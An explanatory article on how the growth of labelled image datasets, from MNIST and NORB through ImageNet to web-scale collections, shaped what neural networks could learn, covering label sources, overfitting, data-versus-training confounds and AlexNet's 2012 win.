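# How the Growth of Labelled Image Data Changed What Neural Networks Could Learn

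## Labels, training sets and how the effect of more data is measured

Image classification means assigning a picture to a category, such as "cat" or "container ship". Since about 2012 the usual tool for it has been the artificial neural network, a mathematical function that computes an answer from a picture's pixel values using many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. The weights start at random values and a training procedure adjusts them using labelled images, so nobody writes rules for recognising cats. A labelled image is a picture stored with a statement of what it shows, which is the answer the network must learn to give.

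The supply of labelled images has grown roughly a millionfold. Until about 2009, most researchers worked with tens of thousands of them. In *Exploring the Limits of Weakly Supervised Pretraining*, Mahajan, Girshick and colleagues (2018) trained networks at Facebook on 3.5 billion Instagram photographs. In *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind used 100 billion images paired with web text. Networks recognise far more than they used to. Over the same period, however, computers also became much faster and researchers redesigned the networks several times, so isolating the effect of the data depends on what each experiment varied.

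### How a network learns from a labelled image

LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015), in a review for *Nature*, describe training as a loop. The network receives a picture and produces a score for each category. A formula called the loss measures how far those scores are from the right answer. The training procedure then calculates whether a tiny increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, and moves the weight a little in the direction that lowers it. In practice, it averages the results over a small batch of pictures before each update, and makes many thousands of updates.

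Suppose a network sorts pictures into three categories (cat, dog and fox) and gives one picture the scores 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1. The usual first step is to turn the scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the sum, which gives 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability of the labelled category. If the label is "cat", the loss is 0.42. The derivative of the loss with respect to each score is the probability minus the target, which is 1 for the labelled category and 0 for the others. This gives −0.34 for cat, +0.24 for dog and +0.10 for fox. Working back through the layers, the chain rule of calculus uses these values to give the derivative of the loss L with respect to each weight w. Each weight is then updated by w ← w − η·∂L/∂w, where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. The update raises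 the cat score for this picture and lowers the other two.

Suppose somebody labelled the same picture "dog" by mistake. The loss becomes 1.42, and the update pushes the cat score down and the dog score up. The procedure treats a wrong label the same way as a difficult picture. If mistakes are random, their effects should largely cancel over many images, but the effects of a mistake that recurs in the same form will not.

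Pictures with several labels need a different target. Mahajan and colleagues gave each of a photograph's k hashtags a target of 1/k. In *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era* (2017), Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues instead set up a separate yes-or-no question for each of 18,291 categories and treated every absent label as a "no". A photograph of an apple in a bowl, labelled only "apple", therefore trains the network to answer "no" for "bowl". Sun and colleagues filled in some missing labels with a hand-built hierarchy, which adds "fruit" wherever the label is "apple".

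### Memorising and the test set

A low loss on the training images is weak evidence of learning, because a network can achieve it by memorising them. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues gave random labels to the images of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and standard networks still fitted the training set without error. Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, ran a similar experiment and also tracked accuracy on unseen images, which stayed near chance, or one in ten for ten classes.

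A network overfits when it fits the training examples so closely that it performs worse on new ones. Researchers therefore judge it on a test set, images kept out of training. How easily a network overfits depends partly on its capacity, which is how complex a function it can represent. The number of parameters is a rough guide to capacity. Attri and Guth measured the capacity needed for pure memorisation by fitting networks to random labels. The required width grew roughly as the 0.4 power of the number of images, so sixteen times as many images required about three times the width.

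A network's capacity also limits how much it can gain from a large training set. When Sun and colleagues replaced the standard million-image training set with 300 million photographs, a 152-layer network gained 3 points on an object-detection test and a 50-layer network gained 1.87. An experiment that uses only a small network can therefore underestimate the benefit of more data.

Large web collections may contain the test photographs, which usually came from the web too. The standard test is ImageNet, a collection of hand-checked photographs. Sun and colleagues found that 5,536 (11%) of its 50,000 validation images, which researchers use to measure accuracy, had near-duplicates in JFT-300M, Google's internal set of 300 million photographs. Removing those images changed the accuracy of their best network only from 79.2% to 79.3%. Mahajan and colleagues, who inspected candidate matches by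 eye, found 150 of the 50,000 in their Instagram set. This overlap doesn't explain the gains in either study.

### What the scores measure

Top-1 accuracy is the share of test images for which the network's first guess is the correct label. Top-5 accuracy is the share for which the correct label is among its first five guesses. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) explains that the contest adopted top-5 accuracy because each image has only one label, even when it shows several things. A picture labelled "strawberry" may also contain an apple, and a network that answers "apple" has made no real mistake. The two scores can differ a good deal, as with the network of Sun and colleagues that reached 79.2% top-1 and 94.7% top-5.

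Single labels also distort comparisons between networks. Mahajan and colleagues asked five people to review each answer that the official labels counted as wrong, and accepted it if at least four agreed with the network. Hashtag training raised top-1 accuracy from 79.6% to 84.2% under the official labels, a gain of 4.6 points, but from 87.5% to 90.4% after the review, a gain of 2.9 points. In both cases, however, it removed a little under a quarter of the errors.

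Researchers use most large data sets for pretraining, which means they train a network on a general collection of images and then adapt it to a particular task. They have two main ways of judging what the network learned.

- Fine-tuning replaces the network's last layer with a new one for the task and goes on training all the weights on the task's own images.
- A linear probe freezes the network and trains only a simple linear classifier on its output.

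Fine-tuning normally gives a higher score than a linear probe, although the gap can be small; Mahajan and colleagues report 84.2% against 83.6% on ImageNet. The linear probe is often better for measuring the effect of pretraining data. If a network is pretrained on one million images and fine-tuned on seven million, the fine-tuning hides most of the effect of the pretraining. Mahajan and colleagues chose the probe for their data-volume experiments for this reason.

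### Where labels come from

The most expensive labels come from people paid to check each picture. For ImageNet, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, looked at candidate pictures from search engines and voted on whether each showed a given category. Russakovsky and colleagues report that each picture in an initial sample from every category received at least ten votes, and an algorithm then decided how much agreement the rest needed. A picture might need five voters for "Burmese cat" but fewer for "cat". Even at three votes each, 14 million accepted pictures would have required more than 40 million paid answers, not counting those for rejected candidates. An independent check found that 99.7% of the labels were correct. Their main fault is that they omit other objects in the picture, such as an apple beside a strawberry.

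All cheaper labelling falls under weak supervision, which means training on labels that nobody produced for that purpose or checked. For example, people add hashtags to their own photographs for their own reasons, so the researcher pays nothing per image for labelling, only for downloading, storage and computing. But users also add tags unrelated to what is visible and leave out tags that would fit. *On The State of Data In Computer Vision* (Emam, Kondrich and colleagues, 2021), a survey from the data-labelling company Scale AI, lists the amount of label noise (wrong, irrelevant or missing labels) in the Instagram set as unknown.

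Automatic web signals are the words around a picture, the links between pages and the behaviour of people using a search engine. An algorithm combines them into a label. The main expense is building the algorithm, and labelling each further image costs almost nothing. For JFT-300M, the process began with over a billion image-label pairs and kept 375 million. Sun and colleagues estimate that about 20% of those are wrong, but they had no way to estimate how many labels are missing. The errors come more often from similar words than from similar appearances, as when pictures of tortoises get mixed up with pictures of tortoise-shell glasses. These mistakes repeat, so adding more data of the same kind won't average them out.

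Captions are text that already accompanies an image on a web page, often the "alt text" that the page's author supplies for readers who can't see the image. Wang and colleagues used alt text and page titles. As with hashtags, nobody is paid per image, though collecting and filtering the pairs costs money. A caption can give far more detail than a category name, including place, action and relations between objects. But it may not describe the image at all, and a page title in particular may describe the surrounding article instead.

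The table puts the main collections in order of date. Its fourth column counts different categories or tags, however many pictures carry each one.

| Data set | Year | Images | Different labels | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1998 | 70,000 | 10 | People (handwritten digits) |
| Caltech-101 | 2003 | 9,146 | 101, plus a background class | Researchers |
| NORB | 2004 | 194,400 | 5 | Researchers photographing known toys |
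| 80 Million Tiny Images | 2008 | 79,302,017 | 75,062 | Automatic: the noun in the search query |
| CIFAR-10 | 2009 | 60,000 | 10 | Paid students |
| ImageNet | 2009 | 14,197,122 | 21,841 | Paid online workers |
| YFCC100M | 2014 | 99.2 million | No fixed list | Flickr users' tags and captions |
| JFT-300M | 2017 | 300 million | 18,291 | Automatic web signals |
| Instagram 3.5B | 2018 | 3.5 billion | About 17,000 | Users' hashtags |
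| JFT-3B | 2021 | About 3 billion | About 30,000 | Largely automatic |
| LAION-5B | 2022 | More than 5 billion | Free text | Captions |
| WebLI-100B | 2025 | 100 billion | Free text | Captions and page titles |

Some of these totals overstate the number or variety of images a network trained on. ImageNet's total of 14 million dates from August 2014, but most papers use "ImageNet" to mean the contest set, which has 1,281,167 training images in 1,000 classes. The 194,400 photographs listed on NYU's *NORB* page show only 50 toys, each photographed from 36 angles and 9 camera heights, under 6 lighting conditions and through two lenses.

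CIFAR-10 illustrates how much smaller a dataset can become when people check its labels. Its images come from 80 Million Tiny Images, whose original labels were too unreliable to use, and the students relabelled fewer than one in a thousand of the larger set's images. The creators of 80 Million Tiny Images withdrew it in 2020, after Abeba Birhane and Vinay Prabhu found racist and misogynistic slurs among its labels.

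### More images or more training

The standard way to study the effect of data volume is to train the same network on subsets of different sizes and plot the scores as a learning curve. Sun and colleagues did this with 10, 30, 100 and 300 million images and found a log-linear gain, meaning that the score improved by a fixed amount each time the data grew by the same factor. Later studies more often fit a power law to the error. Sun and colleagues evaluated each network after four passes through its subset, so networks given more images also trained for longer. This makes it hard to separate the effect of more data from the effect of longer training, a problem that also affects later studies.

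Unique images are the different pictures in a training set. Image presentations are the total number of times the network receives a picture during training, including repeats. Four passes over 10 million images make 40 million presentations, while four passes over 300 million make 1.2 billion. The network with thirty times as many images therefore also gets thirty times as much training, which takes thirty times as much computation. A curve of score against number of images can't show on its own whether the extra images or the extra training raised the score.

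| Unique images | Presentations in 4 passes | Passes needed for 1.2 billion presentations |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 40 million | 120 |
| 30 million | 120 million | 40 |
| 100 million | 400 million | 12 |
| 300 million | 1.2 billion | 4 |

Sun and colleagues' results show that extra training helps even without new pictures. On COCO, a test of finding and naming objects, their network scored 35.0 after 1.3 passes over the 300 million images, 36.1 after 2.6 and 36.8 after 4. The effect was larger with the much smaller ImageNet, where the score rose from 27.4 after 12 passes to 34.5 after 150. A network that stops after four passes over 10 million images has therefore probably stopped too early, which would make the learning curve look steeper than the added pictures alone would. Training on the full 300 million images also stopped early, after four of about ten scheduled passes, and those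 four took two months on 50 graphics processors.

Attri and Guth measured the same imbalance on a small scale. The number of passes their networks needed to fit 95% of the training labels followed a + b/n, where n is the number of images. With correct labels, a was about 10 and b about 75,000, which gives about 12 passes for CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images and 34 for a sixteenth of them. The networks were tiny and the measure was fit to the training set, so the numbers won't carry over to billions of photographs, but they illustrate how giving networks the same number of passes favours the one with more images.

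The alternative is to fix the total number of image presentations, counting repeats. Wang and colleagues trained every network for up to 100 billion presentations, which meant 100 passes over 1 billion images, 10 over 10 billion or one over 100 billion. This isolates the value of a new image compared with repeating an old one. The method has its own bias, because 100 passes may cause overfitting on the smallest set and make the largest look better by comparison. They also evaluated their networks at eight earlier points, from 3 billion presentations upward, which can show whether performance with a small set peaked sooner. Repeated images are also often not identical, because training programs commonly crop or mirror them at random each time.

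Mahajan and colleagues increased training with the size of the dataset, but less than proportionally. They used 300 million image presentations for a set of 3.5 million images, about 86 passes, and 7 billion for the full 3.5 billion, or 2 passes. Training therefore grew 23-fold while the number of images grew a thousandfold, so the effect of more data is still confounded with that of more training, but much less than with a fixed number of passes.

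Showing two networks the same number of images, counting repeats, takes the same amount of computing only if the networks are the same size and the images have the same resolution. The networks that Mahajan and colleagues compared needed between 8 billion and 153 billion multiply-and-add operations per image, a nineteenfold difference.

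## Networks trained on tens of thousands of images, 1989 to 2009

Neural networks could read handwriting well enough for commercial use long before they could name the objects in ordinary photographs. The training sets for both tasks were roughly the same size, but photographs varied more than handwriting, so a small set covered less of their variation.

### Reading digits

In *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network* (1989), Le Cun, Boser and colleagues at AT&T Bell Laboratories trained a network to read zip codes from American mail. The training set held 7,291 handwritten digits and 2,549 printed ones, each scaled to 16 by 16 pixels. After 30 passes, which took about three days on a workstation, the network misread 3.4% of the test digits. All the errors were on handwritten digits, about 4.6% of which were misread. A mail-sorting system can pass doubtful cases to a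 person, and when the network rejected 9% of the handwritten digits, its error rate on the rest fell to 1%.

Fewer than ten thousand examples were enough partly because the designers built some knowledge of images into the network. A layer in which every unit connects to every pixel has far too many weights to learn from so few examples. In a convolutional network, each unit receives only a small patch of the picture, here 5 by 5 pixels, and a whole grid of units shares one set of weights. A stroke detector learned in one corner therefore works everywhere else, and the network doesn't need separate examples for each position. The first layer had four such grids, each with 576 units and only 26 different weights. The next layer averaged over blocks of four units, which made small shifts matter less. In total, the network had 98,442 connections but only 2,578 free parameters.

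*Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998) introduced MNIST, which became the standard test for programs that read handwritten digits. Its images came from two collections made by the US standards institute NIST, one written by Census Bureau employees and the other by high-school students. NIST had intended the employees' neater digits for training and the students' for testing, so a bad score might only have reflected the change of writers. LeCun's group mixed the collections, using digits from 250 of the students for training and from the other 250 for testing. Their network LeNet-5, with 60,000 parameters, misread 0.95% of the test digits. A linear classifier misread 12%, and a nearest-neighbour method, which labels a new image according to the most similar stored ones, misread 5%. Banks in the United States used a system built around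 LeNet-5 to read millions of cheques.

The same paper contains an early study of data volume. LeCun and colleagues trained LeNet-5 on 15,000, 30,000 and 60,000 digits, and the test error was still falling at the largest size. They cited earlier work on the gap between test and training error, which shrinks approximately as

E_test − E_train = k(h/P)^α

where P is the number of training examples, h is a measure of capacity, k is a constant and α lies between 0.5 and 1. Doubling the examples should therefore cut the gap by between 29% and 50%.

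The researchers had no more real digits, so they made 540,000 distorted copies by shifting, stretching, squeezing and slanting the originals. With these copies, error fell from 0.95% to 0.8%. Both runs used 1.2 million image presentations, so longer training can't explain the gain. The gain is small, though, given that they put the uncertainty in each figure at about 0.1 percentage points.

### Why objects were harder

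Le Cun's group chose handwritten digits in 1989 because they made a relatively simple vision task. The digits were black on white, usually well separated from the background, and fell into ten categories. Chairs in photographs are harder to recognize because they can face any direction, appear in any light, and be half hidden behind a table. Chairs also differ from one another much more than handwritten sevens do.

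In *Invariant Recognition*, a set of slides, LeCun, Chopra and colleagues (2005) argued that methods based on stored templates were "doomed" because the number of templates needed grows exponentially with the number of ways a picture can vary. In the NORB photographs of toys, for example, combinations of camera height, angle and lighting produce 1,944 views of one toy. Adding ten horizontal positions, ten vertical positions and five sizes would raise that to 972,000, still against a plain background.

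LeCun, Huang and Bottou (2004) built NORB for *Learning Methods for Generic Object Recognition with Invariance to Pose and Lighting* to control this variation. They painted all 50 toys the same colour and used greyscale pictures, which left shape as the only reliable clue. The toys fell into five categories (animals, human figures, aeroplanes, trucks and cars), with five toys of each for training and five others for testing. They then cut the toys out of the photographs and placed them on increasingly difficult backgrounds. The table shows one convolutional network's results.

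| Test pictures | Training examples | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Centred, plain background | 24,300 pairs | 6.8% |
| Shifted, rotated and rescaled | 243,000 pairs | 7.1% |
| The same, on textured backgrounds | 291,600 pairs | 10.6% |
| The same, with clutter and a second object | 291,600 pairs | 16.7% |
| The same clutter, one camera only | The same pictures, used singly | 39.9% |

Changes in an object's position and size caused few errors once the training set included them. Clutter caused many more, and without a second camera to provide depth information, the network misclassified two in five cluttered pictures. With the second camera, it still mistook 20% of the cars in the cluttered test for trucks. The training set had many pictures of cars, but they showed only five different cars.

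The main rival was the support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that compares a new picture with selected training examples. The best SVM had an error rate of 12.6% on the plain pictures, against 6.6% for the best convolutional network. Training an SVM on the larger sets was impractical because the size of its optimisation problem grows with the square of the number of examples. The computation needed for each pass of network training grows only in proportion to that number. This advantage mattered little while most object data sets held a few thousand pictures.

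### Caltech-101, PASCAL VOC and CIFAR-10

Fei-Fei Li and colleagues at the California Institute of Technology compiled Caltech-101 in 2003. They gathered pictures from web image searches and sorted them by hand into 101 categories, such as pianos and ants, with roughly 40 to 800 pictures in each. Researchers usually trained on 30 or fewer pictures per category, which is at most about 3,000 in all.

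Methods with hand-designed features were the most accurate on Caltech-101. A typical system described each small patch of a picture by the directions of the edges in it, then matched the patch to the nearest entry in a fixed vocabulary of a few hundred patch types. It counted how often each type occurred in different parts of the picture and gave the counts to a support vector machine. The system learned only the vocabulary and the final classifier from data. Lazebnik, Schmid and Ponce reached about 65% accuracy this way in 2006.

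High scores on Caltech-101 were poor evidence that a system could recognise objects in ordinary photographs. The objects were mostly large, centred and unobstructed, and the compilers had flipped some pictures so that aeroplanes and motorcycles all faced the same way. Pinto, Cox and DiCarlo showed in 2008 that a simple model of the first stage of visual processing in the brain could match the leading systems on Caltech-101, but it did little better than chance at telling cars from aeroplanes when their position, size and viewing angle varied enough.

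The PASCAL Visual Object Classes contest, which European researchers ran from 2005 to 2012, used less tidy pictures. Its 2007 edition had 9,963 photographs from Flickr, in which annotators had drawn boxes around 24,640 objects of 20 kinds. One task was to identify which kinds of object a photograph contained, and another was to locate each object. Patch-counting systems with SVMs did best on the first task. The most influential method for the second was the deformable part model of Pedro Felzenszwalb and colleagues. It combined an edge template for a whole object with smaller templates for parts such as wheels. The parts could shift a little from their usual positions, but larger shifts lowered the match score.

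CIFAR-10, the newest of the three, instead used small images, 32 by 32 pixels, of things such as cats, ships and trucks. Networks could train on it quickly, and researchers came to use it to test new network designs.

### Explanations for the weakness of deep networks

Most vision researchers at the time believed that a recognition system had to be carefully designed by someone who understood the task. In the 2017 republication of *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton recall that the leading vision conference rejected a paper by LeCun and his collaborators on the grounds that a neural network gave no insight into how to design a vision system.

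Many neural network researchers worried instead that a network with many layers was too difficult to train from random weights. In his slides, LeCun (2006) asked whether the field had solved this problem and answered "NO!", although he added that structure such as convolution helps. One cause was the type of unit then in use, whose output flattens out for large inputs. The chain rule multiplies the slopes of successive layers, and the slope of the common logistic unit is never more than 0.25. Over ten layers, these slopes multiply to less than one in a million, so the early layers hardly change unless large weights compensate. Geoffrey Hinton and others responded by first training each layer without labels to give the network a better starting point.

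Krizhevsky and colleagues consider the pessimism about random weights a mistake and say that deep networks had needed "far more labeled data and hugely more computation". They wrote this after winning the 2012 ImageNet contest with a network trained on 1.2 million images, and the statement does not specify how much data and computation each contributed. Their results on CIFAR-10 suggest that design mattered as well. In 2010, a convolutional network pretrained on unlabelled images had an error of 21.1% on that data set, and Krizhevsky and colleagues later reached 11% with a four-layer convolutional network. They also found that a four-layer network fit CIFAR-10 six times faster when they replaced units whose output flattens for large inputs with units that pass positive inputs through unchanged.

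### More data with simple methods

The first strong evidence that more training data improves learning came from outside neural network research, beginning with work on language. In *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation*, Banko and Brill (2001) studied the choice between easily confused words such as "then" and "than". Well-edited text needs no labelling for this task, because the writer has already chosen the right word. They trained four simple learning methods on up to a billion words, a thousand times more than anyone had used for the task, and tested them on a million words from the *Wall Street Journal*. Average accuracy over ten sets of words rose log-linearly with the amount of training text, up to the full billion words. Error fell from 3.8% with a million words to 1.2% with a billion for "then" and "than", and from 18.2% to 9.8% for "among" and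 "between".

Accuracy plotted on a linear scale seemed to level off as the training text approached a million words. Banko and Brill point out in their companion paper, *Mitigating the Paucity-of-Data Problem*, that such a curve could lead researchers to stop collecting text. The ranking of methods also changed with scale. A learner that only counted neighbouring words was among the best at a million words and the worst at a billion. Yet when trained on ten million words, it beat every other method trained on one million.

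More text could not solve every problem. Banko and Brill examined a sample of the errors that one method still made after training on a billion words. They judged that 57% came from contexts too rare to have appeared in training, which more text might fix, and 42% from sentences where the nearby words didn't determine the right choice. *A very very large corpus doesn't always yield reliable estimates*, a 2002 reply, reported that even the estimated frequencies of some single words did not stabilize within a billion words.

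Free labels also had to be accurate. Banko and Brill tried labelling text automatically, keeping only the cases on which ten classifiers agreed. For "among" and "between", accuracy rose from 81.8% to 83.4% with ten million words, then fell to 82.5% with 500 million. When they kept every automatic label, accuracy dropped to 53.2%.

Hays and Efros (2007), in *Scene Completion Using Millions of Photographs*, found a similar benefit with unlabelled pictures. Their program filled a hole in a photograph, such as one left by removing a truck, with a piece of another photograph. It searched 2.3 million Flickr photographs for the 200 scenes most similar to the damaged picture, comparing the direction of edges in each part of the picture and its coarse colours. It then aligned each match with the border of the hole, blended it in and offered the user the 20 best results. Twenty viewers judged 37% of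 the completed pictures to be real, compared with 10% for an earlier method that reused material from the same photograph and 87% for untouched photographs.

Early trials with ten thousand photographs had been "very discouraging", but results improved greatly with a million. This part of the evidence is informal, because the viewers never compared results from collections of different sizes. However, LIACS's *Scene Completion* reports that a group rebuilt the system and also found ten thousand photographs too few and several million enough. Hays (2009), in his thesis *Large Scale Scene Matching for Graphics and Vision*, stated that matching would not solve all of computer vision. He noted that similar landscapes appear often in a large collection, but a particular arrangement of people in motion may never recur.

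Antonio Torralba, Rob Fergus and William Freeman applied the same idea to recognition in 2008. They took 75,846 nouns from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words by meaning, and searched for each on seven image search engines. Over eight months they downloaded 97 million pictures, which they shrank to 32 by 32 pixels because they lacked the storage for anything larger. After they removed blank and duplicate pictures, 79 million remained, and these became the dataset 80 Million Tiny Images. To label a new picture, their program found its nearest neighbours in the collection and counted each neighbour's noun as a vote, with a vote for "dachshund" also counting towards "dog" and "animal". Results improved as the collection grew. For people, who appear in many web pictures, this crude method came close to the accuracy of detectors designed specifically to find them.

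Nobody had checked the nouns or the pictures. The slurs that Birhane and Prabhu found had come from WordNet, and the search engines had returned pictures for them. As a result, the creators withdrew the data set in 2020 and asked other researchers to stop using it and delete their copies. They didn't try to repair it because there were so many pictures, each too small to make out reliably, that they thought inspection by hand could not guarantee the removal of everything offensive.

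In a 2009 essay, *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*, Alon Halevy, Peter Norvig and Fernando Pereira of Google argued that simple models with a great deal of data tend to beat elaborate models with less. They wrote that speech recognition and machine translation had advanced furthest because people already produce transcripts and translations for their own purposes, and researchers could use these as training examples. Few people had any such reason to produce the annotations that other language tasks required.

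These results did not show that deep networks would benefit from more data in the same way. A nearest-neighbour method keeps every example, so a larger collection improves its chance of finding a close match. A network has to compress its examples into a fixed number of weights, and may lack the capacity to use additional examples. One of Banko and Brill's methods, the perceptron, is a single-layer neural network, but it worked on features that people had chosen. The experiments suggested that large collections were worth having, but did not show whether a network could learn its own features from them.

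### What faster processors did with small sets

Dan Ciresan and colleagues at the Swiss institute IDSIA then showed that networks could become much more accurate without new images. In 2010 they used graphics processors to train large, fully connected networks, with no convolution, on the 60,000 MNIST training digits, distorting them afresh before every pass. Their best network misread 0.35% of the test digits. In 1998, LeCun's group had trained a much smaller network of this kind on the same 60,000 digits, and it misread 4.5%, or 3.8% when they added distorted copies.

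Ciresan's group went further with convolutional versions, which won a 2011 contest to recognise German traffic signs. They were 99.46% accurate, above the human average of 98.84%, after training on about 39,000 photographs and distorted copies of them. In 2012 a combination of four of the group's networks had an error of 2.7% on the cluttered NORB pictures, according to Wizwand's list of published results, *Object Classification on NORB (test)*. The network of 2004 had an error of 16.7%, and the previous best was 5%. Training on the whole set instead of only its first part reduced a single network's average error from 4.7% to 3.4%, even though every version of a toy came from the same photographs.

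These results weaken the claim that deep networks needed more labelled data to succeed. On small sets, they mostly needed more computing power and better ways of using the existing images. But distorting images to create extra training examples works only where the designer knows which changes preserve the label. German stop signs all follow one design, so shifting, tilting and rescaling a few hundred photographs covers much of what a driver will see. Chairs differ in design, and researchers needed new photographs to capture those differences because stretching a picture of a kitchen chair can't produce an armchair. Even with 1.2 million photographs, Krizhevsky and colleagues found that their 2012 network overfitted badly unless they added shifted and mirrored copies.

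## ImageNet and the network that won its 2012 contest

The 1.2 million photographs came from ImageNet, a collection that Fei-Fei Li began at Princeton University in 2007. According to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, compiling an earlier dataset, Caltech-101, had convinced her that recognition programs improved with larger and more varied training sets. For ImageNet, she used as a guide the vision scientist Irving Biederman's estimate that an average person recognises about 30,000 kinds of object.

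### How Li's group built ImageNet

Deng, Dong and colleagues took the categories for *ImageNet* (2009) from WordNet, the dictionary that also supplied the nouns for 80 Million Tiny Images. WordNet gives each meaning its own entry, so a river bank and a bank that lends money are separate categories. It also arranges the entries from general to specific, for example from "carnivore" through "dog" to "husky". The group planned to find an average of 500 to 1,000 pictures for most of WordNet's roughly 80,000 noun entries, or about 50 million in all.

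The group next collected candidate pictures from search engines. Only about one search result in ten matched the category, so each category needed thousands of candidates, but search engines returned at most a thousand or so pictures per query. The group therefore searched for every synonym of a category and added words to the queries from the more general entries above it, as in "whippet dog" and "whippet greyhound". They also translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. After removing duplicates, they had more than 10,000 candidates per category on average.

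People then had to check the candidates. Li first planned to hire Princeton undergraduates, and Li and Deng (2017), in the slides *Where have we been?*, show the calculation that ended this plan:

40,000 categories × 10,000 pictures × 3 checks ÷ 2 checks per second = 600 million seconds ≈ 19 years

The work would have taken one person 19 years without a break. The group next considered letting a program do part of the sorting, but decided that the collection would then be only as good as the best recognition programs of the time. They solved the problem with Amazon Mechanical Turk, where about 49,000 workers in 167 countries checked pictures for ImageNet between 2007 and 2010.

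Each worker saw a set of candidates with the definition of the category and a link to Wikipedia, and marked the pictures that contained the object. The instructions told workers to accept pictures in which the object was partly hidden or surrounded by clutter, which made ImageNet less tidy than Caltech-101. From the votes on each category's initial sample, the group calculated how likely a picture was to be correct after any given combination of answers. Deng and colleagues give these values for two categories:

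| Votes so far | Chance that "cat" is correct | Chance that "Burmese cat" is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 yes | 85% | 69% |
| 2 yes | 97% | 83% |
| 3 yes | 99% | 90% |
| 2 yes, 1 no | 85% | 68% |
| 1 yes, 1 no | 46% | 49% |

People kept voting on each remaining picture until the chance that it belonged in its category reached a fixed threshold. If the threshold were 95%, two yes votes would be enough for a cat, but even three would not be enough for a Burmese cat. About a fifth of the categories ended up with very few pictures. Some things, such as the vespertilian bat, rarely appear on the web, and others, such as "two-year-old horse", are hard to identify from a picture.

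An independent check of samples of mammals and vehicles, in both specific and general categories, found that 99.7% of the labels were accurate. Russakovsky and colleagues later inspected 1,500 test images from the ImageNet contest and found five errors, which is also 99.7% accuracy.

Deng and colleagues also tested whether the checking improved recognition. They labelled photographs of 16 kinds of animal by finding the 100 most similar pictures and counting their labels as votes, as in the experiments with 80 Million Tiny Images. They searched once among the unchecked candidates for ImageNet and once among the checked pictures, both shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. The checked pictures gave better results, although there were more than ten times as many unchecked ones. A method that compared local details in full-size pictures did substantially better still. At least for these simple methods, accurate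 labels and higher resolution mattered more than the number of pictures.

### Doubts and the first contests

Many colleagues thought the project was a mistake. Understanding AI quotes a mentor who told Li in 2007 that she had "taken this idea way too far". Others doubted that the learning methods of the time could benefit from so many pictures. When the group presented ImageNet at a leading vision conference in 2009, the organisers gave it a poster session instead of a talk. By then, it held 3.2 million pictures in 5,247 categories. It later grew to 14 million pictures, well short of the planned 50 million.

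Li started an annual contest in 2010 to attract interest. The full collection was too large to distribute easily, so the organisers chose 1,000 categories. Russakovsky and colleagues explain that they first picked categories at random and removed obscure ones. No category could contain another, so "dog" could not appear beside "husky". The first contest had 1.26 million training images, whereas that year's entire PASCAL data set had 19,737 images in 20 categories.

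To test whether programs could make fine distinctions, the organisers replaced 90 of the categories with dog breeds in 2012, which brought the number of breeds to 120. The training set then reached the size it has kept since, with 732 to 1,300 images per category. The organisers collected another 150,000 images for validation and testing, and kept the test labels secret.

The first two contests produced little progress. Support vector machines with hand-designed features won both, and a million checked photographs had not transformed the methods that most vision researchers used. The 2010 winner had a top-5 error of 28.2%, and the lowest error published on the same test set over the next two years was 25.7%. Li began to wonder whether ImageNet was too much for most algorithms.

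### The winning network

Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered the 2012 contest with a convolutional network now called AlexNet. Their entry had a top-5 error of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. It averaged the predictions of seven networks, two of which had first trained on all of ImageNet. A single network trained only on the contest images had an error of 18.2%, still well below the runner-up's.

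AlexNet resembled LeNet-5, the digit-reading network of 1998, but had 60 million parameters instead of 60,000. It has five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. The convolutional layers share weights across positions, so they need only about 2.3 million parameters. The last convolutional layer outputs 9,216 numbers, and connecting each of them to all 4,096 units in the first fully connected layer takes about 38 million weights. The connections to the next layer of 4,096 units take another 17 million, and those to the 1,000 outputs take 4 million.

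Krizhevsky and colleagues trained the network for about 90 passes through the 1.2 million images, which took five to six days on two graphics processors (GPUs). Each GPU had only 3 gigabytes of memory, too little for the whole network, so the team put half of the network on each and let the halves exchange results only at certain layers.

### Twelve million bits for 60 million parameters

Even with 1.2 million images, a network this large could easily overfit. Krizhevsky and colleagues explain this by counting how much information the labels supply. A label that picks out one of 1,000 categories supplies log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, which is as much as the answers to ten yes-or-no questions. CIFAR-10 has only ten categories, so each of its labels supplies log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. Multiplying by the number of training images gives:

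- ImageNet contest set: 1,200,000 × 10 = 12 million bits
- CIFAR-10: 50,000 × 3.32 ≈ 166,000 bits

The contest set has 24 times as many training images as CIFAR-10 but about 72 times as much label information. Its labels still supply only 0.2 bits for each of AlexNet's parameters. CIFAR-10 would supply less than 0.003 bits per parameter for a network of that size.

By the same count, the labels on LeNet-5's 60,000 training digits supplied about 199,000 bits for 60,000 parameters, or 3.3 bits each. By this measure, AlexNet was far less constrained by its labels than the 1998 network, because the number of parameters had grown a thousandfold and the number of images only twentyfold.

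The count is a rough guide to the risk of overfitting and cannot predict accuracy. It treats every label as independent, though a second photograph of the same chair adds little to the first. It also leaves out how a network's design, such as the shared weights in its convolutional layers, limits what it can learn.

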